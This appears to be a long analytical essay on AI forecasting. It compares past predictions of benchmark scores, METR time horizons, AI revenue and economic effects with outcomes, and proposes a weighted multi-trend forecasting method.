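A convincing test would start with technologies chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as every entry on a list of emerging technologies published in a given year. The researchers would define each sign in advance and have several people score every technology independently. They would then publish three forecasts for each technology, one assuming no change, one assuming the trend continues in full and one adjusting the trend for the signs. They would include every technology in the results, even those that had vanished by the end.

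If 40% of the high-scoring technologies reached wide use and 15% of the low-scoring ones did, such a study would need about 50 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could add old technologies to the sample if the scorers did not know the outcomes. An AI model trained only on texts from before the forecast date might serve as such a scorer. Vartanova and colleagues looked for hindsight in a similar way, by comparing the ratings of older AI models with those of newer ones that could have learned how recent products fared.

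The study also includes a small test of the right kind. It predicts how many people will own each of eleven products in 2027, all launched in 2025 or 2026. These predictions may not be very accurate, because the same ratings did not beat a no-change forecast of how ownership moved between 2022 and 2025. It may be easier to identify what makes a product popular than to predict when it will become popular.

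Some larger disagreements will also be settled within a decade. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* includes cost forecasts for 2030 from experts and formulas. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has questions for 2030 on green hydrogen, air capture and the share of electricity from wind and solar power.

Geothermal power may be the clearest test of whether unit size, complexity and customization predict how fast a technology's costs fall. In 2024 the International Energy Agency used expert opinion to project that geothermal costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. Hopes for such a fall rest partly on new designs that fracture hot rock or circulate fluid through sealed wells. Experts who rated these designs for the study of experience rates judged them more complex than existing plants and at best slightly less in need of customization.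 The study therefore forecasts no rapid global fall in costs, though it allows for large reductions in the United States. If geothermal costs do collapse worldwide by 2035, an advance prediction based on these three traits will have been wrong.

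## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Since 2021, several groups of forecasters have made predictions about AI for specific dates, which anyone can now compare with events. Their forecasts of test scores and revenue were often too low. Most correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment so far. Company leaders, by contrast, often promised progress earlier than it came.

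### Benchmark scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. The best AI system then scored about 7% on the MATH benchmark. Forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. They did better on computer vision, where their forecast for recognising actions in short videos was close and they expected slightly too much progress in recognising images altered to fool the system.

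Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience with AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table gives the survey's median forecasts for five benchmarks. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1.

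| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

People who answered the survey late had an easier task because, soon after it opened, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra answered about a week before the announcement. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

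LEAP's broader panel did worse. Todd, who joined it in August 2025, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists' forecasts. Todd reports that the score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

LEAP's forecasts also covered the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025.

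A reader of the institute's article pointed out that these percentages come from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The question also counts the best score on any edition of the test, so a single lucky result can decide the outcome. The forecast was clearly too low as an answer to that question, but the score is a poor measure of how far the forecast underestimated AI's programming ability.

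Todd partly blames his low forecasts on misreading how benchmark scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. A forecaster can roughly straighten the curve by working with the odds, the number of problems solved for each one missed.

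On FrontierMath, the odds rose from 0.02 to 0.69 in 2025, or about 34-fold. Extending that growth by nine months gives a forecast of 91% for September 2026, close to the actual score of 94%. But a forecaster who started from o3's 24% instead of the earlier 2% would have predicted only 55%, so working with odds helps only if the starting point is sensible. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises the more basic objection that a benchmark can rank AI systems but cannot show how much better one is than another.

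### Time horizons

Percentage scores are of little use to forecasters once AI systems approach 100%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, therefore measures the length of the tasks they can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human experts on software tasks, then fits a curve showing how an AI system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. Both lengths refer to how long the task takes a human expert, and the AI usually finishes several times faster.

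In April and May 2026, LEAP asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. With more than seven months of the year left, this was already above the public's median and close to those of the experts and superforecasters.

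Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the eight months left in the year would take about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months, whereas horizons had recently been doubling about every four. The panel's longer forecasts imply an even sharper slowdown. The median expert gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median member of the public gave even odds that it would by 2037. Yet growing from 3.4 to eight hours takes only another 1.2 doublings, or about nine months even at one doubling every seven months.

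Cotra made a similar forecast for the 50% horizon. On January 14, 2026, the longest measurement was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and about 40 hours. In February, METR put the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. In early March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

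METR could not measure Opus 4.6's time horizon precisely with the tasks it had. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data were compatible both with almost no progress since Opus 4.5 and with a horizon already far above Cotra's forecast. METR estimated that only 19 of its tasks took humans more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Cotra relied as much on what AI agents had built, including a web browser and a compiler, as on the 12-hour figure.

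The human completion times behind METR's time horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in these times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Forecasters can therefore trust METR's trend more than its individual figures.

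The same multiple can also mean different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This might explain some of the earlier growth, but not the growth that surprised LEAP. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, the leading model in August 2025, so the later rise to three hours was almost entirely in the harder range above 30 minutes.

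### Halfway between two trends

In early 2025, Todd could see that AI had progressed faster since 2024, but he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. He says his forecasts were too low because he often chose a number halfway between the newer trend and the older one, and the faster trend continued.

Cotra's forecast is a good test of this explanation because she described how she made it. She calculated that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, then raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that horizons had historically doubled every 210 days, but every 135 days in 2025. The table extends both trends from the release of Opus 4.5 in late November 2025.

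| Forecast | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Historical trend | 18 hours |
| Cotra in January | 24 hours |
| 2025 trend | 38 hours |
| Cotra in March | Over 100 hours |

On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's January median was a little over a third of the way from the slower trend to the faster one. This fits Todd's explanation, but accounts for only part of what she later saw as her error. Trusting the 2025 trend completely would have raised her forecast from 24 to 38 hours, but her revised guess was more than four times the original. The rest of the revision came from signs of further acceleration. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR later estimated that progress on Anthropic's own combined index of benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, though the cause is uncertain.

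LEAP's forecast fits less well, because the panel's median matched the older trend rather than falling between the two. Its members answered in the spring of 2026, even though more than two years of faster growth had been recorded by then. Todd's forecast for the same measure was 6 hours, about what a doubling every four months would give. He says that by the end of 2025 he had stopped choosing values between the two trends.

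Moving forecasts partway back toward the older trend was a reasonable use of shrinkage at first, while the recent record was short. Forecasters also had a specific reason to expect a slowdown. Companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures. Such spending can multiply quickly while it is small, but not once it makes up much of the budget. *METR Time Horizons* used this argument to predict a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The argument may still prove right, but each further year of fast growth should have moved forecasts closer to the newer trend.

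### Revenue and use

Forecasters underestimated AI revenue by more than they underestimated most benchmark scores. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Old data caused about half of this error. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The rest of the error arose because revenue actually grew 4.8 times.

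Cotra made nearly the same mistake, forecasting $17 billion. For December 2026 she expected $110 billion, with a 60% chance that the figure would be between $60 billion and $300 billion. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. LEAP's superforecasters had expected those two companies to be at $90 billion at the end of the year. Todd himself forecast $225 billion, which he concedes may be too high.

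*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues, describes how AI might become vastly more capable than humans within a few years. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. In September 2026, its largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year, while Anthropic's actual revenue was about $65 billion a year.

AI use at work also exceeded the LEAP panel's forecast, but by a smaller margin. Todd reports that most panelists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Epoch AI found that forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. They expected 2%, but the actual share was about 0.6%. People can pay for AI and use it daily while still considering inflation or immigration a bigger problem for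 the country.

Forecasters may have done worse on revenue because they had less to extrapolate from. Most of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts in the survey described a past growth rate, often a doubling or tripling each year, but many did not say which data they meant.

### Work and the economy

AI can score better on tests without making people more productive. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports alongside the rapid growth in time horizons. After the trial, the programmers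 still believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

The trial was small, with a 95% interval for the slowdown of 2% to 39%, and it tested tools that soon became outdated. By February 2026 METR was measuring a speed-up of between 4% and 20%. It considered that too low, because the programmers who found AI most useful had become reluctant to join a study that might randomly assign them to work without it. The original forecasts were wrong for early 2025, but they may have been only a year or two early.

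METR's horizon tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that help explain the gap. They are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. The human completion times come from people new to the task, who take longer than someone who knows the project. The experienced programmers in the 2025 study already understood their code, so they had less to learn from the AI, and they had to check and correct what it wrote.

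In more recent tests, AI models still fell short on real work. In November 2026, Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). In the same month, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

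Researchers disagree about how much shorter AI time horizons are in everyday work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared a benchmark-based estimate for September 2026 with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The benchmarks implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, but his ratios implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tests.

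Part of the disagreement may come from using different success rates. Redwood Research discusses the 50% horizon, whereas Naam's largest gaps are at 80%. If AI fails at a fifth of real tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions, it can't exceed 80% success even on short tasks, so its 80% horizon will look very short even if it completes many long ones.

A writer at Redwood Research also describes an error in the opposite direction. The writer had expected the 50% horizon to be about four times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tests, but now thinks the factor is around 20. The same AI systems can therefore be far ahead of or far behind a forecast, depending on the kind of work.

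Some forecasts about jobs clearly expected change too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has since admitted his mistake. For the whole economy, Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. But GDP seldom changes much in a year or two, so a forecast of no change would have done equally well. Their success is therefore weak evidence that they could predict a large effect.

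LEAP's panel expects the largest effects to be decades away. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such AI exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. The median superforecaster's corresponding date was 2047. Together, the expert figures imply a 40% chance by 2050, rising to 50% in the late 2050s.

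These dates are much later than simply extending recent benchmark trends would suggest, but they are for a more demanding milestone, which requires an AI system to do at least 90% of the useful tasks in every such occupation, including work that nobody can check automatically. The panel has also begun to expect more from AI. In the summer of 2025, superforecasters most commonly compared AI's impact by 2040 with that of a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. By the spring of 2026, they most commonly compared it with that of a technology of the century, such as electricity.

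### Forecasts that were too fast

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) found that AI was not writing 90% of code by September 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* also judges that Amodei was probably wrong, though perhaps not by much. Whether he was right depends partly on whose code is counted, since AI companies adopted the tools far sooner than most other employers.

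Also in March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's definition, which includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI has since proved famous conjectures in mathematics. In METR's November tests, however, models were weaker at judgment than at coding, so success across most disciplines looks unlikely in the few months that remain.

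Todd suggests that when a company leader said something would happen in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months worked fairly well over the past 18 months. Self-driving cars fell much further behind their promised dates, so this rule of thumb may apply only to software, or only to these few years.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures other than revenue. One commenter on tdo's page read the scenario's graph as showing an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, but the best measurement in April 2026 was only 1.5 hours. Another noted that the scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores reaching 85% by the end of August 2025. Actual scores were about 75% then and 80.9% at the end of the year.

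In February 2026 the AI Futures Project publicly graded its own scenario, estimating that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It later raised the estimate to between 70 and 90%. At that pace, something the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take 22 to 29 months. These estimates average very different measures, so fast revenue growth can hide slow progress elsewhere. The project had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, because METR had not yet published its trial. The project says this made the later grade lower than progress during 2025 deserved.

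Todd adds that *AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought single most likely, and that their median dates were later. Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions. One milestone he forecasts is the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for this milestone became earlier over three months, moving from late 2029 to mid-2028.

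A scenario that predicted progress roughly 10 to 40% too fast was still more accurate on many measures than forecasts that were years too slow. But forecasts of fast progress were not always more accurate. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected them later. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

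### How the choice of questions affects the record

People who write forecasting questions prefer measures that seem likely to change. Benchmark designers usually pick tasks that current AI systems mostly fail, so scores have plenty of room to rise. If AI makes no progress on a test for years, researchers lose interest and forecasters stop hearing about it. The forecasts that people discuss therefore come disproportionately from the parts of the field where progress is fastest.

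This does not by itself make forecasts too low, because a forecaster can take into account that the question was chosen for its interest and raise her forecast. But it limits what the errors show about other measures. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of Metaculus forecasts, which found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. An average over benchmarks alone would have missed those overestimates.

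Choosing which forecasts to review after seeing results is more misleading. If AI passes a forecast for the end of 2026 in April, the forecast is already known to be too low, but no forecast can be shown to be too high until the year ends. Suppose ten forecasts will turn out too low and ten too high. By October, AI might have passed six of the low ones, while the high ones would all still be undecided. A reviewer who counted only the forecasts with known results would find six underestimates and no overestimates, even though the full set was balanced.

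Most of the recent evidence has this weakness. Todd wrote in October, Cotra revised her forecast ten months early, and the LEAP results attracted attention because AI reached the predicted levels so soon. Todd reduces the problem by also listing the forecasts that seem on track and the one that may be too high. The survey for 2025 avoids it because the organisers scored every benchmark after the year ended. Its record is more balanced, with two forecasts almost exact, two too low and one too high.

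Flawed benchmarks can also distort the record. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good benchmark, because AI models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure raises scores without a matching rise in ability, which makes forecasts look too low, while faulty tests make forecasts look too high. Forecasts for this benchmark were too high even though models had seen some of the problems.

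The rapid gains on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tests came from the same few companies' models, so they count as little more than one surprise. Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and LEAP are closer to independent evidence, since they were spread over five years and mostly involved different forecasters. Forecasters in all three underestimated language models, and LEAP's panel did so even though the earlier misses were already public.

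## How to forecast advanced AI in light of this record

Forecasters have underestimated AI test scores and revenue but have been roughly right about GDP. A single forecast of "AI progress" would hide this difference, so it helps to forecast capability (what AI systems can do), adoption (how much people use them) and economic effect (the change in output, wages and jobs) separately. Adoption can stall while capability grows, and a company can adopt AI without producing more.

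### The signs applied to AI

The table assesses AI at the end of 2026 by the signs that separated fast growth from hype. It uses copies of a model in place of small units, and the last row adds the question about limits that the earlier scores left out.

| Sign | Capability | Adoption | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long measured trend | Strong since 2019 | Strong but short | Not visible in GDP |
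| Rapid replication | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Paying users | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Growing investment | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Useful before fully reliable | Strong | Depends on the work | Depends on the work |
| Few permissions | Strong | Depends on the field | Depends on the field |
| Far from limits on power, chips and money | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

AI capability meets these criteria best. METR's time horizon data go back only seven years, but a quantity that at least triples every year can be distinguished from chance much sooner than a price that falls by 10% a year. Investment is also a better guide to progress in AI than in most fields, because AI performance has risen fairly regularly with computing power.

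The limits are harder to judge. A company can copy a finished model for almost nothing, but every running copy needs chips and electricity. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, or almost $6 million over 250 working days. Chip factories and power lines take years to build, and investors may stop paying before chips or electricity run short. If the largest training run cost $1 billion and the cost tripled every year, it would reach $243 billion after five years. The case of processor clock speed is a reason to ask how many more doublings each limit allows.

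Adoption depends heavily on reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to Udinmwen, the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving running trained models. A programmer can tolerate such failures if she can spot them easily, but a hospital often can't, and it may also need a regulator's approval. Adoption should therefore be fast where people can easily check the output and slow in fields such as medicine and driving.

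Even when predicting capabilities, forecasters have to specify whether they mean performance on tests or in ordinary work. Naam found that the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted.

So far there is little evidence of AI's economic effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13%, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found similar declines, but they were not clearly linked to whether firms had adopted AI.

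### A forecast built from several trends

A forecaster who can't tell whether a recent increase in growth will last can consider several trends instead of picking one, give each a weight, and change the weights as measurements arrive.

The weights given to different trends should draw on more than one reference class. Most technologies that improved for decades kept close to their long-run rate, which favours the long-run trend. Processor clock speed and aircraft speed stopped rising, so the possibility of no further improvement also deserves some weight. In recent AI forecasts, the newer, faster trend was usually the better guide. These classes are too small to give exact weights, but writing the weights down lets other people see where they disagree.

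Suppose the longest 50% time horizon is 5 hours at the start of a year. With no change, it is still 5 hours a year later. The long trend, at about two doublings a year, gives 20 hours, and the recent trend, at one doubling every four months, gives 40. The forecaster chooses weights of 10%, 50% and 40%. Because horizons grow by multiplication, she averages their logarithms:

exp(0.1 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln 20 + 0.4 × ln 40) = 23 hours.

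The ordinary average, which gives large values more influence, is 26.5 hours. Logarithms suit this range of tasks because Fithian found that, for tasks that take humans more than about 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time.

The result could also land above or below each trend. Suppose its natural logarithm varies around each trend with a standard deviation of 0.4, so that about two thirds of results fall within a factor of 1.5 of the trend. The combined forecast then has a median of 25 hours, a mean of 29 hours and a 60% chance of a result between 14 and 42 hours. This is almost exactly what Cotra forecast in January 2026.

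To update, the forecaster multiplies each weight by how probable the new measurement would be if that trend were right, then rescales the weights so they add up to 100%. Suppose a new model is measured at 12 hours after three months, when the three trends imply 5, 7.1 and 8.4 hours. The table shows the updated weights if the measurement is as uncertain as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and if it is accurate to about 10%.

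| Trend | Horizon after a year | Starting weight | After an uncertain 12 hours | After an accurate 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 hours | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| Long trend | 20 hours | 50% | 48% | 21% |
| Recent trend | 40 hours | 40% | 46% | 79% |
| Median forecast | | 25 hours | 28 hours | 48 hours |

The measurement shifts weight toward the faster trend. It also raises the level from which every trend continues, because an AI system that can really do 12-hour tasks will not lose that ability. The shrinkage formula gives the size of that increase. In this example, the level moves 9% of the way from the trend to the measurement if the measurement is uncertain, and 80% of the way if it is accurate.

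This procedure would have been too cautious in 2026. By September, the benchmark-based estimate that Naam used for the 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, higher than the year-end forecast for the easier 50% horizon. The list of trends was too short. A measurement of 12 hours was higher than any of the three trends implied, so the forecaster should have considered adding a faster one.

A doubling every two months, for example, would give 320 hours after a year. Including this trend from the start with a weight of 10%, and reducing the other weights in proportion, raises the median only from 25 to 27 hours but doubles the mean from 29 to 60. A forecaster who reports only the mean may be giving a figure that depends largely on one unlikely outcome. An accurate measurement of 12 hours would raise the trend's weight to 37%, but the uncertain one would raise it only to 12%.

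Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that good measurements are becoming scarcer. Changes in method can also look like progress. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises measured horizons by 28 to 47%, so a forecaster should compare only figures that METR calculated in the same way. She should also test other estimates of her trends. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since, and using those rates would change the 20 and 40 hours in the example to 15 and 50.

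### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The main reason to include a faster trend is a possible feedback loop, in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. Progress keeps accelerating only if this help grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Estimates of the rate of improvement ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR found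 no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were still very unsure how to interpret much of it.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most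 bullish of the group, gave the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues reached the new dates by several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. In the project's simulation of AI progress, the runs that matched METR's findings for November had a median of February 2027.

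These dates are less independent than they look, because most of the methods rely on Anthropic's recent acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Starting from METR's lower figure of 1.4 gives a speedup of only about 1.3.

Keeping only the simulated runs that match an estimate also treats the estimate as true. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the simulation gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Suppose a forecaster accepted 4% and thought METR's finding was ten times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it was not. She should then raise her probability to about 29%, which still leaves the speed-up less likely than not. Someone with other evidence of acceleration could reasonably go higher.

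Forecast dates also depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project explained that Kokotajlo had lowered the 80% time horizon he thought necessary for full coding automation from three years to one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. An earlier revision, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), had placed full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model did.

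Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that compounding acceleration would naively lead to superintelligence within a year. LEAP's median expert does not expect AI to outperform leading professionals in all non-physical work until around 2050. METR's evidence justifies putting substantial weight on continued acceleration, but not dropping the slower trends. Most of the measured gains are on tasks with checkable answers, and a superhuman researcher would also need good judgment on questions without them.

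### From capability to economic effect

Even very capable AI might change the economy slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people must turn an invention into products and then reorganise their work around those products. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal technologies although both transformed society. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. Most of the benefit came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

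In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) apply the argument to medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If discovery took four years and trials took eight, instant discovery would shorten the total by only a third. They see this as a reason to look for faster ways to test drugs, since institutions can change.

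Self-driving cars and the programmers who worked more slowly with AI are evidence that AI will spread slowly. The growth of AI revenue is evidence against this, at least for software that people can start using the same day. The time electricity took to spread is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, although both probably require people to reorganise work.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself. The AI Futures Project expects such a discontinuity, so the framework cannot show that the project's dates are wrong. Kapoor and colleagues have started testing whether this exception applies by asking AI agents to do open-ended research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the test regularly, and acceptances would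 be good evidence that the exception is starting to apply.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. A forecaster can assign probabilities to both views without finding one. Someone who gives slow diffusion a 70% chance and rapid transformation a 30% chance should report both probabilities, because an average of the two scenarios may describe a future that neither side expects.

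Many economists take a position close to slow diffusion. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be at least moderate. The survey's definition of moderate progress included AI being able to do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days. Yet the median respondent in every group expected annual GDP growth of only 2.5%, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts. Over 25 years, the extra half point would make the economy about 13% larger.

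Respondents also considered a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% and expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. The researchers attribute about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

Differing views on economic effects explained more of the experts' disagreement than differing views on the pace of AI progress. The blogger theahura (2026) takes almost the opposite view in *AI is not a normal technology*, arguing that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will be able to do everything people can.

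The survey doesn't quite refute this, because its rapid scenario covers most tasks, not all. Suppose AI does 60% of the work in an economy instantly, and everyone moves to the remaining 40%, which they do no faster than before. Output can then rise to at most 2.5 times its previous level. Spread over 25 years, that increase would add 3.7 percentage points to annual growth. If AI could do the remaining 40% as well, this limit would disappear. Two economists can therefore agree that AI can do most tasks but disagree about growth because they make different assumptions about which tasks remain.

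The economists gave outside-view reasons for their forecasts, including historical base rates and how long earlier technologies took to spread. These reasons are stronger for GDP than for benchmarks, because GDP growth has stayed near its usual rate while progress on benchmarks has not. But they cannot rule out a new growth mode like those Hanson identified, so a forecast centred on 2.5% GDP growth is reasonable only if it leaves some probability for much faster growth.

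### How much evidence the claim needs

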